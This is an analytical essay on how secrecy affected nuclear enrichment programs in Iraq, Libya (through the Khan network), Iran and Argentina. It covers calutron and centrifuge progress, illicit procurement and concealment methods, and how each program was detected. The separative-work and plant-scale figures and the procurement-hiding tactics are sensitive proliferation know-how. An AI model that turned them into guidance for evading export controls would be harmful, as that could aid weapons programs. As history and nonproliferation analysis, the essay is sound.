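Tarmiya had no security fence, although it lay inside a large military zone. Its electricity came through an underground cable. The Federation of American Scientists reports that its chemical plant had triple filters to keep traces of uranium out of the air. The filters were reportedly meant to prevent detection, but they would also have protected workers. A substation on the site could supply 175 MW, whereas a centrifuge plant with the same planned output would need about 0.1 MW.

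Davis and Kay give an estimated cost of $2–3 billion for Tarmiya. The table compares the plan with what Iraq had achieved when the war began in January 1991.

| | Planned | Achieved by January 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage separators | 70 | 8 running, 17 being assembled |
| Share of the time that a separator runs | 55% | 15–25% in one example |
| Second-stage separators | 20 | 1 being assembled, never tested |
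| Output | 15–30 kg of HEU a year | About 0.6 kg in total, enriched to 4% on average |

The beams in that one example were also only approaching two-thirds of their planned strength. If all eight separators performed the same way, the plant was working at about 2 to 3.5% of its planned first-stage capacity. Iraq had begun installing separators in January 1990, at about one a month. At that rate, it would not have installed all 70 until late 1995.

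Iraq later gave the inspectors slightly different production figures. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* reports 640 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 7.2% from Tuwaitha and 685 grams enriched to 3% from Tarmiya. Together they contained only about 67 grams of uranium-235, while a bomb needs many kilograms.

The cost estimates are much less certain than the production figures. Albright puts the enrichment effort at more than $1 billion, and Hymans gives $1 billion for ten years of work on the bomb. Davis and Kay put Tarmiya alone at no less than twice that. They counted the value of all the equipment and personnel and did not break the total down, which may explain part of the gap. Even by the lowest estimate, Iraq spent $1 billion and got almost nothing for it. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector whom Hymans quotes, called the program a "spectacular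 failure."

In late 1987 Iraq also decided to build a copy of Tarmiya at Ash Sharqat, about 200 km northwest of Baghdad. Iraqi companies built it from the Yugoslav plans. Iraq told inspectors that the second plant could replace Tarmiya if it was destroyed, or double the output of HEU. Iraq first planned to start both plants at about the same time, but later decided to leave Ash Sharqat empty until Tarmiya was working. A spare plant was an expensive way to prepare for an attack like the one on Osirak, but secrecy didn't create the need for it, since an open plant would have been at least as easy to bomb.

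### Why progress was so slow

Secrecy made it harder to buy even ordinary goods. Tarmiya needed almost 1,500 high-voltage power supplies, and Iraqi officials worried that buying so many from a few companies would alarm foreign governments. They bought about 40 in small orders and had Iraqi engineers copy them. They also accepted a lower grade of graphite than they wanted, to avoid needing export permits.

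The magnets needed about 10,000 tonnes of soft iron. Iraq ordered large iron cores from European foundries as rough castings, which did not reveal what they were for, and finished them in its own workshops. It also wanted to make the iron itself, and a foreign contractor built a foundry in 1988. But the contract did not cover the know-how for this kind of iron, and the foundry could not produce it until June 1990. Iraq may have left out the know-how because asking for it would have revealed too much, or it may have planned badly.

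In another case Iraq clearly gave up a faster option to avoid exposure. In 1987 it asked two German companies for a foundry to shape uranium into bomb parts, claiming it was for tungsten. The companies recognized the lie but offered to sell the foundry anyway, for about $120 million, or $200 million with buildings. According to *Secrecy*, another of the Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, a review panel that included Jaffar called the project "another Osirak," because German staff would learn where the site was. Iraq turned the offer down and later bought similar equipment piece by piece. Cost may have mattered too, since Saddam had ordered the review when the projected cost of the weapon work passed $1 billion.

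These examples show that secrecy slowed Iraq down, but two political scientists who have studied the program mostly blame other causes. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Saddam had weakened the Iraqi state to protect his own power, leaving nobody able to plan and check a complicated technical project. She writes in her 2016 article *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* that in 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. Saddam could not tell how the work was going, and the scientists spent days in meetings blaming one another for delays.

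*Unclear Physics* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes a meeting in April 1987 at which Jaffar told senior colleagues that the calutron team would miss its deadline. Pilot trials still weren't giving reliable results, and other methods had made little progress because the calutrons had taken most of the resources. The meeting lasted for hours, and participants, who remembered it as the most stressful of the program, decided not to tell Saddam about the delay.

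Jacques Hymans argues that Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, ruined the program by bullying its scientists, setting them against each other and demanding abrupt changes of method. In 1987 Kamel asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long it would take to get a first machine running. Obeidi thought it would take two years but said one, and Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and an expensive rotor cracked on its first test.

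That story explains trouble in the centrifuge program better than it explains the calutrons. Kamel took over the calutron work only in November 1988, according to *Nuclear*, a 2004 report by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated Iraq's weapons programs after the 2003 invasion. By then the work had been in serious trouble for at least a year and a half. Braut-Hegghammer's explanation fits the dates better, and she thinks the program was beginning to make progress after the reorganization that put Kamel in charge.

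Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer also disagree about how close Iraq came to a nuclear weapon. Hymans believes the program had collapsed from within by 1991. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Davis and Kay found well-made equipment and excellent engineers, but could not say whether all 70 separators would ever have worked as designed. Albright estimates that Tarmiya could not have produced its first 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium before 1993 unless Iraq obtained partly enriched uranium to start from. Iraq asked Brazil for some around the end of 1989, but Brazil refused. Installation was so slow that even 1993 seems optimistic.

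Secrecy could still have played a large role under either explanation, because scientists could more easily hide bad news from Saddam when no outsider could review the program. But an open program under the same government would still have had frightened scientists and feuding managers.

### Centrifuges with foreign help

The calutron program can be roughly compared with Iraq's centrifuge program, whose managers accepted much more foreign help. Obeidi's group moved to a separate site in August 1987 and began with an old design that used a lot of power and vibrated badly. Kamel ignored Saddam's rule against seeking help from abroad, and in August 1988 German engineers came to Baghdad with design data from the European centrifuge industry.

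Progress was then much faster. In 1990 a single test machine achieved 1.9 separative work units a year. At that rate, 1,000 machines could make about 10 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, the program's target. Iraq was still years from a working plant, as it planned to have 100 centrifuges running by mid-1993 and 500 by early 1996. But within about two years of the Germans' arrival, it had a centrifuge good enough to build in quantity, whereas the calutron team had needed about eight years to start up its first production machines.

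Foreign help also made the centrifuge program more visible. The Iraq Survey Group notes that outsiders knew of it before 1991, although not how large it was. Hymans writes that Kamel's black-market buying was so blatant that even the least attentive watchdogs had begun to notice by the end of the 1980s. Nobody outside Iraq had identified the calutron program. The comparison is inexact because building one test machine is a much smaller achievement than building a plant, but it suggests that doing without foreign experts delayed Iraq's main program by years and kept it hidden.

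Fear of discovery could also make Iraq hurry. In late 1988 the centrifuge managers debated whether to buy manufacturing equipment before they had a tested prototype. Buying early would waste money if the design changed, but waiting would give Western intelligence agencies more time to learn about the program and obstruct the purchases. They decided to buy at once, according to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks.

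### The crash program of 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, when neither enrichment program was close to producing material for a bomb. That month the leadership ordered a crash program to build one weapon within six months. The uranium would come from fuel for Iraq's research reactors. Iraq had bought this fuel legally from France and the Soviet Union, and the IAEA was inspecting it. The Wisconsin Project reports that it contained about 41 kg of uranium-235.

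By December 1990 Iraq had installed equipment to recover the uranium, and hoped to have 26 kg of HEU within two or three months. But the weapon itself was not ready, and the project was several months behind schedule when the bombing began in January 1991. Kamel had told Saddam in the fall of 1990 that Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb, which Braut-Hegghammer says was untrue. After nine years of secret enrichment, Iraq's quickest way to get enough material for a weapon was still to seize fuel it had imported openly. It could do this only once, and inspectors would have noticed at their next check that the fuel was gone.

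### How the calutrons came to light

Before the war, inspectors knew of only one nuclear site in Iraq, Tuwaitha. *Spinning in place*, a chapter in Hymans (2012), reports that the IAEA's director of safeguards had praised Iraq's "exemplary" compliance with the treaty shortly before the discovery. American intelligence had missed more than half of Iraq's major nuclear weapons sites.

The Americans first realized that Tarmiya was important by accident. During the war, analysts thought it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory, but it was not a priority. Early in the campaign, an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hauling equipment out of it. That reaction led the Americans to destroy both Tarmiya and the identical buildings at Ash Sharqat in heavy raids, though they still didn't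 know what the plants were for.

The ceasefire required Iraq to declare all its nuclear weapons work, but its April 1991 declaration left out the enrichment programs. When the first inspectors reached Tarmiya in May, the Iraqis said it was a factory for electrical transformers. They had laid fresh concrete where machinery had stood and painted walls to cover traces of uranium. But the inspectors could see that the main hall had been built to take an enormous amount of power, with 132 transformers of 1 MW each in the buildings beside it. The inspectors ruled out centrifuges and missiles as the site's purpose.

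During that first visit, an Iraqi who said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge calutron project fled the country. His testimony made Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat much easier to understand. In May and early June, observers also saw Iraqis near Tuwaitha and Tarmiya repeatedly burying, digging up and moving large round objects that looked like magnet parts. More than 20 of these objects were on trucks, and another 50 to 80 trucks carried boxes under tarpaulins.

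On June 23, 1991, inspectors tried to see this equipment at a military base at Abu Gharaib. The Iraqis kept them out, but the inspectors photographed some of the boxes through a fence. When Iraq let them in three days later, the base was empty. Until then the inspectors had always given at least six hours' notice. On June 28 they arrived unannounced at another military compound, at Fallujah. Guards again refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back and heading into the desert. Other inspectors drove 30 km around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed it. Iraqi security men shot at them and searched them but did not find the film.

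Iraq then assembled a different convoy and let the inspectors examine it for two days. Under strong UN pressure, it admitted to the calutron program in July and helped inspectors recover the equipment from the desert. Most of it had come from Tarmiya. Iraq still denied that it intended to build a bomb until September, when a team led by Kay found design documents and staff records in Baghdad. Iraqi forces held the team in a parking lot for four days. The crash program stayed secret until Kamel defected in 1995.

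### Why analysts had dismissed calutrons

Nobody had been watching for calutrons, because specialists regarded them as obsolete. The United States had found a cheaper method in 1945, and every other established nuclear power had either done the same or never relied on calutrons. Davis and Kay describe the failure to consider calutrons as a major error by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. Even after inspectors began to uncover the program, some experts found it hard to believe that Iraq had chosen calutrons.

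Analysts also judged the method by its wartime performance. Oak Ridge had needed 1,152 machines and a huge number of operators, a scale that seemed impossible for Iraq to match or hide. Iraq planned to use only 90 separators at each plant, with several beams in each separator. Modern computer controls would shorten the stoppages between batches and let the machines run more than half the time. These improvements had not yet met Iraq's hopes at Tarmiya, but they made a far smaller plant conceivable.

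Politics may have reduced the attention Iraq received. Washington favored Iraq in its war with Iran, and Davis and Kay suggest that the IAEA's annoyance with Israel over the Osirak raid also helped Baghdad. Gsponer had warned in a 1980 paper that electromagnetic separation was a growing danger, and he mentioned Iraq by name. He and his coauthors later concluded that Western governments had known about the program and found it useful not to interfere. The evidence for that is weak, because his warning rested on a conversation about a magnet, and most experts would have found it easy to dismiss. The experts were largely right that calutrons were a poor way to make a bomb, but they wrongly assumed that a government with plenty of money and electricity, and few alternatives, would reject them for that reason.

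## Libya's purchase of a centrifuge program from the Khan network

Between 1997 and 2003, Libya ordered a complete uranium enrichment plant from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan, who also sold it the drawings for a bomb. Iraq had tried to build its own enrichment program. Buying a plant would, in theory, let Libya skip years of development despite having little industry. But Libya never received a working plant, and American and British intelligence agencies were watching the sellers for years before the program ended.

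### Early failures

Libya had plenty of uranium, having imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), the agency's final account of the program. But Libya had no way to turn the concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. In the early 1980s it looked for a conversion plant fairly openly. It held discussions with a Belgian company and the Soviet Union, and in 1982 it even asked the IAEA for help with making uranium fluorides, but none of these efforts produced a plant.

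Libya's secret purchases went little better. In 1984 it ordered a portable conversion plant from a Japanese company through an intermediary. The plant came in modules, without assembly or operating instructions and without the equipment for making hexafluoride, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (May 2004). Libya stored the modules around Tripoli for years and did not assemble most of them until 1998.

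In the 1980s Libya also obtained microfiche drawings for a pilot plant that would extract about 10 kg of plutonium a year. The engineers who worked on the design knew that the job was secret and that the plant would be in a hot, dry climate, but not who the client was. The most sensitive parts of the design were missing, and Libya received no equipment for the plant. Meanwhile, a foreign expert spent about ten years helping Libyan technicians develop a centrifuge of their own. When he left in 1992, they still had no working centrifuge.

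### Khan's offer

Khan had worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment consortium, and took copies of its centrifuge designs home to Pakistan in 1975. He built a network of mostly European suppliers to equip Pakistan's enrichment plant, and later used the network to sell to other countries, including Iran.

In January 1984 Khan offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official, who turned it down because Libya lacked the skilled people and industry to use it. Further talks from 1989 to 1991 led to a deal for drawings and parts. Libyan officials told the IAEA that the information was worth less than they had paid. In 1992 the UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya over the 1988 bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered remained in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later saw it there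 and received some of it.

Libya at first hid these early dealings from inspectors, telling them its work with Khan began in 1995. It corrected that account in 2007 and 2008, after members of the network had contradicted it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*.

The large orders followed a 1997 meeting in Istanbul, to which Khan brought his business partner, Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan based in Dubai. Tahir later described the network to the Malaysian police, and a press release by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) sets out his account. Much of what is publicly known about the middlemen comes from this account, though Tahir had reasons to play down his own part.

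### What Libya ordered and what arrived

Libya bought two types of centrifuge, which it called the L-1 and the L-2. Both were Pakistani versions of European designs, and the L-2 was more advanced. Libya first ordered 5,000 L-2s, then raised the order to 10,000. In *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, Albright and Hinderstein (2006) estimate that a plant with 10,000 L-2s could have provided about 50,000 SWU a year, enough to produce roughly 250 kg of weapons-grade uranium, or more than ten bombs' worth. The table combines their findings with the IAEA's.

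| Item | Ordered or promised | In Libya by December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| L-1 centrifuges | 20 complete machines and parts for 200 more | The 20 machines and most of the parts |
| L-2 centrifuges | 10,000 | Two samples, one of them unfit for uranium gas, and many parts, but no rotors |
| Uranium hexafluoride | 20 tonnes | About 2 tonnes |
| Equipment to make hexafluoride | Promised | None |
| Workshop for making centrifuge parts | Machine tools, furnaces and training | Most of the equipment |
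| Bomb design | Drawings and notes | 95–97% of the drawings |

A large shipment of equipment for moving uranium gas through the L-2 plant also never arrived, according to a follow-up IAEA report with the same title (August 2004).

The shortage of hexafluoride alone would have stopped the plant. Two tonnes of it contain enough uranium for about 6 kg of weapons-grade material, a quarter of what the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The plant would have used about 80 tonnes a year at full capacity. Libya had enough uranium concentrate to supply it for nearly 30 years, but could not convert the concentrate to hexafluoride.

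The bomb design was for a warhead that China had tested in 1966 and later passed to Pakistan. Libya received it in late 2001 or early 2002 and handed it over two years later in two plastic shopping bags. Albright and Hinderstein write that the drawings were precise enough for Libya to make most of the components with high confidence that they would work. But the warhead was too big for Libya's missiles, and Libya told the IAEA that it had never checked whether the documents were genuine. The agency called this surprising, given how much effort Libya was putting into enrichment, but found nothing to contradict it.

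### A plant made in thirteen countries

An L-2 centrifuge has about 100 different components, so the order came to roughly a million parts. Khan could sell his older machines from Pakistan's surplus, but he could not fill an order this large that way, so the network placed the work with companies in several countries. The IAEA lists thirteen countries that the network used to make or ship the goods.

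Dividing the work kept most of the suppliers from knowing what they were helping to build. In Malaysia, Tahir gave a precision engineering firm called SCOPE, with about 30 permanent staff, an order for 14 types of aluminium component. The staff believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. A Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, supervised the work, took back each drawing when the part was finished and erased the files from the factory's computer. Malaysian nuclear experts who later saw photographs of the parts could not say for certain that they belonged to a centrifuge.

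But people who don't know what they are making cannot easily correct mistakes in it. The network's South African branch is the best example. The Los Angeles Times reconstructed the branch's work from court documents and interviews in *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. In late 1999 Tahir asked Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer living in South Africa, to find a company to build "certain pipe work systems." Wisser brought in Johan Meyer, who had worked in South Africa's own enrichment program. Meyer realized the system was for a nuclear plant, but nobody would tell him where it was going. Tahir refused to meet him and had Wisser pass messages by telephone.

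The Pakistani drawings were so poor that Wisser had to lend Meyer an engineer to improve them. In May 2003, two visitors who said they were Egyptians came to inspect the system. Meyer gave them a list of questions but never got answers. By then he had built and tested a two-story network of pipes and pumps for 1,000 centrifuges. He took it apart and packed it into 11 shipping containers, which were still in his factory when the police arrived in September 2004.

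The network also wanted Meyer to make rotors, and in late 2000 it shipped him a special lathe from Dubai. The right steel was not available in South Africa, so the lathe sat in the factory for months before it was sent back to Dubai and then to Libya. Albright and Hinderstein note that most of the items found in Libya had come through Dubai, some of them more than once. An open buyer would have dealt with one main contractor, who would have known that the steel was unavailable before shipping the lathe.

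Secrecy also disrupted the work inside Libya. In 2002, for security reasons, Libya moved its centrifuge equipment to a new site before it had finished installing any of its three small test cascades. It also moved the Japanese conversion plant, which it had first tested in early 2002, without using uranium. Libyan engineers trained in several countries, but the IAEA reports that nobody gave them practical training in assembling or operating a centrifuge.

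Like a buyer of smuggled AI chips, Libya could not sue a seller who cheated it. It paid for special pipes for its workshop that the German middleman Gotthard Lerch never managed to obtain. Some of the used Pakistani equipment was so bad that Khan had to replace it, according to Daniel Salisbury's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), an article for the London defense think tank RUSI. So Libya had some leverage, presumably because Khan wanted the rest of the order, but it had no other protection.

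### What the $100 million covered

Sources usually put the price of Libya's purchases at $100 million, but they differ on what that covers. The *Los Angeles Times* article on South Africa gives it as the value of everything the network sold Libya over ten years, including the warhead design. The newspaper's later article, *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005), gives it as the price agreed in 1997 for a complete bomb-making factory, much of which Libya never received. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, wrote in his memoirs that the American estimate surprised the Libyans because they thought the price was $200 million. None of these figures includes the uranium from Niger, the failed purchases of the 1980s, or Libya's own staff and buildings.

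Only some of the money can be traced. The Malaysian order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the exchange rate then. A South African official valued Meyer's piping at $33 million. NTI's *Libya Nuclear Chronology* (2011) puts Wisser's commission for finding Meyer at $1 million and Lerch's price for his specialist knowledge at $4.7 million. When Wisser pleaded guilty in 2007, the court made him forfeit 6 million rand and €2.85 million held abroad, according to an American embassy cable published by Scoop. Together, these were several times his commission, although his convictions also covered dealings with Pakistan.

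Salisbury describes Khan's prices as high, and they probably were for retired Pakistani machines. But the price of the whole plant looks almost reasonable, since it was at the bottom of the Office of Technology Assessment's range for a slightly larger centrifuge plant. The middlemen's margins were therefore a minor part of what secrecy cost Libya, which lost far more by paying for a plant that arrived incomplete.

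### How the network came to light

Foreign intelligence services found Khan hard to watch while he worked from Pakistan. That changed around 2000. The Libyan order required new factories, and Pakistan's new military ruler, Pervez Musharraf, had begun auditing Khan's laboratory and eventually removed him as its head. Khan moved production to Malaysia and South Africa, where Western agencies could probably intercept his calls and e-mails more easily. Tenet later said of this period that "we were inside his residence, inside his facilities, inside his rooms."

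The *Los Angeles Times* gives a timeline based on a British government inquiry. By April 2000, intelligence showed that Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. Five months later, intelligence agencies learned that his network was mass-producing centrifuge parts, and by mid-2002 they had concluded that it was central to a Libyan weapons program. They kept watching because they hoped to break up the whole network and wanted to protect their sources. While they watched, Khan delivered the warhead design, at least 18 months after they had identified Libya as a suspected customer.

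Members of the network realized in the summer of 2002 that someone was watching them. They began shredding papers and deleting e-mails but kept working. The Malaysian factory sent its first shipment to Dubai that December and its fourth the following August.

British intelligence learned of the August shipment in advance. The cargo was loaded in Dubai onto a German-owned freighter, the *BBC China*, with papers describing it as used machine parts. In early October 2003, after the ship had passed through the Suez Canal, American and Italian authorities had it diverted to the Italian port of Taranto. They removed five containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts, including 2,208 casings.

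Albright and Hinderstein report that the searchers missed many Turkish-made centrifuge parts that were also on the ship. One container reached Libya in March 2004, three months after Libya had renounced the program, and the Libyans reported it to the IAEA. Tahir told the Malaysian police a great deal but did not mention the South African branch, which American investigators found by tracing the lathe. Dividing the work among many suppliers hid parts of the network even from agencies that had penetrated it, but it did not hide that Libya was the customer.

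Relying on outside sellers also exposed Libya to sabotage. The NTI chronology, citing *The New York Times*, reports that Tinner's family took part in a secret operation to supply Libya and Iran with damaged equipment. The Swiss government destroyed files on the family at American urging, so it may never be clear how much of Libya's equipment was sabotaged.

### Why Libya gave up the program

Muammar Qadhafi, Libya's leader, renounced the program on December 19, 2003, about eleven weeks after the seizure. American officials told the *Los Angeles Times* that the seizure had finally persuaded him. But the seizure cannot explain why Libya started talking, because Libya had opened the talks in March, as the invasion of Iraq began. Qadhafi's son Saif and his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told the British then that they wanted to "clear the air" about unconventional weapons.

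*Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017), an article in a CIA journal, is the best account of the negotiations and is based partly on interviews with participants. Stephen Kappes, the CIA officer who led the talks, thought the Libyans wanted foreign investment in their decaying oil industry and access to Western education. He also thought the speed of the American victory in Afghanistan had impressed them. Robert Joseph, the White House official who negotiated the final statement, sensed that the capture of Saddam Hussein three days earlier weighed heavily on them. These impressions come from American negotiators, some of whom had a policy to defend.

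Libya wanted an end to sanctions, and its negotiators tried to begin the last meeting with that subject. But an earlier easing of sanctions had not ended the program. The UN suspended its sanctions in 1999 after Libya handed over two Lockerbie suspects, without requiring it to disarm. Libya then stepped up its nuclear purchases, according to an American official quoted in a *Financial Times* story carried by Zawya (2004). In 2003 the United States offered nothing until it could verify that Libya was disarming.

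The seizure changed what Libya was willing to admit. For six months its negotiators had avoided any commitment to inspections. On October 7, days after the ship reached Taranto, a British officer showed them the evidence, and they agreed to a technical visit that month. The Libyans said that people unaware of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. During the first visit they still withheld details of the nuclear work, and it took more intelligence in late November to get them to disclose almost all of it.

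War and sanctions therefore seem to explain why Libya wanted a deal, and the seizure best explains why the deal included the centrifuges. If Qadhafi had already decided in March to give them up, he had little reason to let the purchases continue. The program's poor state probably also made it easier to trade away, though no Libyan document confirms this.

American officials also disagreed about whether the Proliferation Security Initiative, a new agreement among governments to intercept such cargoes, deserved credit for stopping the ship. Condoleezza Rice cited the interception as a success for the initiative. Tenet wrote that the initiative had almost nothing to do with it. Tobey thinks the governments would almost certainly have stopped the ship anyway, but that the agreement made it easier.

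### How far Libya was from a bomb

The evidence is against Qadhafi's 2009 claim that Libya had been close to making a nuclear weapon. Libya had enriched no uranium and had no rotors for the L-2. In January 2004, inspectors found the L-2 parts still in unopened boxes. The IAEA also concluded that Libya could not have designed or made the components of a weapon, even with Khan's drawings.

Albright and Hinderstein think Libya could have been producing significant amounts of HEU by the end of the decade if nobody had exposed the network. The network would still have had to deliver the rotors and a supply of hexafluoride, and Libyan technicians, who had not yet completed a cascade of nine centrifuges, would have had to run 10,000. Khan's people offered continuing technical help, which might have made this easier, but the estimate still looks optimistic.

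Weak technical capacity probably held Libya back more than secrecy did. The clearest evidence is its slow progress with the L-1 centrifuge. Libya received its first assembled machines in 1997 but did not successfully test a single one until October 2000. Missing deliveries do not explain that delay, because Libya already had the machines. Secrecy may have contributed, because the machines were second-hand and nobody had trained the Libyans to run them. But Libya's own centrifuge project had also failed over the previous decade, even though it had an expert available. Braut-Hegghammer, who blames Iraq's failure on a weakened state, makes a similar argument about Libya.

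The concealment premium is unusually hard to estimate here because it depends on what Libya could have obtained openly. Its open requests in the early 1980s had failed, and no legitimate supplier would have sold an enrichment plant to a declared weapons program. Without Khan, Libya would have had to rely on its own engineers, who would probably have taken even longer. Buying in secret gave Libya access to technology it could not otherwise have had, but also made the program depend on dozens of strangers, any of whom could cheat it or lead investigators to it.

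## Secret pilot plants followed by open expansion

Iran, Argentina, Brazil and North Korea all seem to have developed enrichment technology and built a pilot plant (a small plant for testing the process) in secret, then built or planned something larger in the open. If they did this deliberately, they limited secrecy to the stage when it hindered them least. But Iran also began building its main plant in secret and declared it only after an opposition group had revealed the site, so it may have moved into the open more because it was exposed than because it had planned to.

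### Why secrecy costs least at the start

A test cascade and an industrial plant can use the same centrifuge but differ enormously in scale. The table compares three stages of Iran's program, assuming about 100 parts per machine, as in the centrifuges Libya ordered, and about one SWU per machine per year. The second figure follows from nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker's estimate of Iran's capacity in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010). Iran's first machines probably produced less.

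| Stage | Centrifuges | SWU a year | Time to make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test cascade at Kalaye Electric, 2002 | 19 | 19 | 250 years | 2,000 |
| Natanz pilot plant, as planned | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 years | 100,000 |
| Natanz main plant, as planned | 50,000 | 50,000 | 5 weeks | 5 million |

A state can buy 2,000 parts in small orders without attracting much notice, but five million parts require factories and regular suppliers. Khan's network failed to hide even a much smaller order for Libya. A plant of 50,000 machines also needs large new buildings, which satellites can photograph during construction.

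Secrecy does a program little harm at the pilot stage, partly because there is little output to lose. The test cascade would have needed centuries to make enough material for a bomb. Its purpose was to teach engineers to build and run the machines, and they can learn much of that on a small scale.

A small program is also easier to fund quietly. Brazil severely cut its nuclear power program in the early 1980s without hampering the military's nuclear research. *Brazil's Changing Nuclear Goals* (1985), an estimate by the U.S. Director of Central Intelligence, explains that the research needed far less money than the power program, whose projected cost had risen to almost $40 billion.

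A state gains by going public when hiding the next stage would harm it more than the sanctions or attacks it expects disclosure to bring. Open purchasing helps only if suppliers will deal with the state, and they have often refused.

### Kalaye Electric

In 1985 Iran decided to develop centrifuges, and around 1987 it obtained drawings through a foreign intermediary, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). For the first twelve years Iran did most of the work at its atomic energy organization's premises in Tehran. It bought about 2,000 components abroad but said it received no help with assembly or training. Many machines crashed, which Iran blamed on poor-quality components.

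In 1997 Iran concentrated the work at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. The name means "electric goods," and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Kalaye Electric* suggests Iran chose it as a disguise. The Los Angeles Times article *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says* reports that people knew the site as a watch factory. There Iran learned to make all the components itself. It tested a centrifuge with xenon, a harmless gas, in 1998 and with uranium hexafluoride from 1999. In 2002 it fed uranium into a cascade of 19 machines. The highest enrichment it admitted to was 1.2%.

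Together, these tests used only 1.9 kg of uranium hexafluoride, from a shipment of about a tonne that Iran had imported from China in 1991 without telling the IAEA. Iran could legally have kept a workshop secret if it only made centrifuge parts. But Iran had to report the uranium, and once it tested centrifuges with uranium at Kalaye, it had to declare the workshop too.

Iran took about fourteen years to get from the decision to its first test with uranium. Iraq had a usable centrifuge within about two years of the German engineers' arrival. Secrecy probably explains part of Iran's delay, because its engineers had to work from drawings and bad parts with nobody to advise them. But few suppliers would have trained them openly either. In the mid-1990s a foreign company agreed to build Iran a complete uranium hexafluoride plant, but the contract collapsed in 1997 before any equipment arrived.

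### Natanz

Iran began building at Natanz, in the center of the country, in 2001, according to Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programs. The site was to have a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and an underground main plant for more than 50,000. Iran started building the industrial plant before it had run even the 19-machine cascade. That does not fit the simple version of the pattern, in which a state expands only after the technology works.

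The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed the Natanz site in August 2002. The Institute for Science and International Security notes that the group wrongly called it a fuel fabrication plant, which would have been much less sensitive. The institute published satellite images of the site that December. A later comparison, *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, shows that building continued after the exposure, with the smaller underground building apparently gaining a roof between September 2002 and February 2003.

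IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei asked Iran about Natanz in September 2002. Iran agreed to a visit in October, but the visit did not take place until February 21, 2003. Iran then declared both plants. It had installed more than 100 of the pilot plant's casings and planned to finish the rest by the end of the year, according to an IAEA report of June 2003. The main plant was due to start receiving centrifuges in early 2005.

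An American official instead told the Arms Control Association that ElBaradei saw about 164 centrifuges already operating. The IAEA's later record makes that unlikely. Iran first fed uranium into a single machine at Natanz on June 25, 2003, and into a ten-machine cascade on August 19. It was still finishing a 164-machine cascade in October.

Iran took five years at Kalaye to reach 19 centrifuges, but eight months after declaring Natanz it was close to running 164 there. This comparison overstates the benefit of openness, because the engineers at Natanz used skills and machines developed at Kalaye, and much of the equipment was already in place when Iran declared the site.

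Exposure soon set Iran back by more time than openness had saved. In September 2003 the IAEA's board called on Iran to suspend enrichment. Iran agreed on November 10 and signed the Additional Protocol in December. During the suspension, European diplomats told Reuters that Iran had offered to keep a pilot plant of around 500 centrifuges and give up the main one, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Iran later resumed enrichment, but in November 2010 Hecker estimated that it had roughly 8,000 centrifuges installed, of which 4,000 were working. The installed total was less than a sixth of the number planned for Natanz, more than five years after the main plant was due to start receiving centrifuges.

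### Argentina's announcement of 1983

Argentina hid its enrichment work for about five years and then announced it without outside pressure. The program began in 1978, according to *Parallel Power Play* (Dunlap, 2017), a history of the Argentine and Brazilian nuclear programs. The engineers came from INVAP, a new technology company owned by the province of Río Negro. They tested gaseous diffusion at a site called Villa Golf and built the plant in the remote hamlet of Pilcaniyeu.

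Argentina had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had no general duty to declare such a plant. It probably kept the plant secret to avoid losing foreign supplies. The United States stopped supplying enriched uranium for Argentina's research reactors in 1978, and other exporters were tightening their terms. Announcing the plant could have led suppliers to withhold more, and later remarks by Carlos Castro Madero, the head of the nuclear commission, indicated that the plant used some imported equipment.

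On November 18, 1983, Castro Madero announced that Argentina had a working pilot plant, the first module of a larger plant due by the end of 1985. The larger plant would make about 500 kg a year of uranium enriched to 20%. By the separative work formula, that would take about 19,000 SWU a year, enough to make weapons-grade uranium for roughly four bombs a year instead. Doing that much separative work by gaseous diffusion would take about 5.5 MW of continuous power, at least twelve times as much as centrifuges would need, so the larger plant would have been much harder to hide than the pilot.

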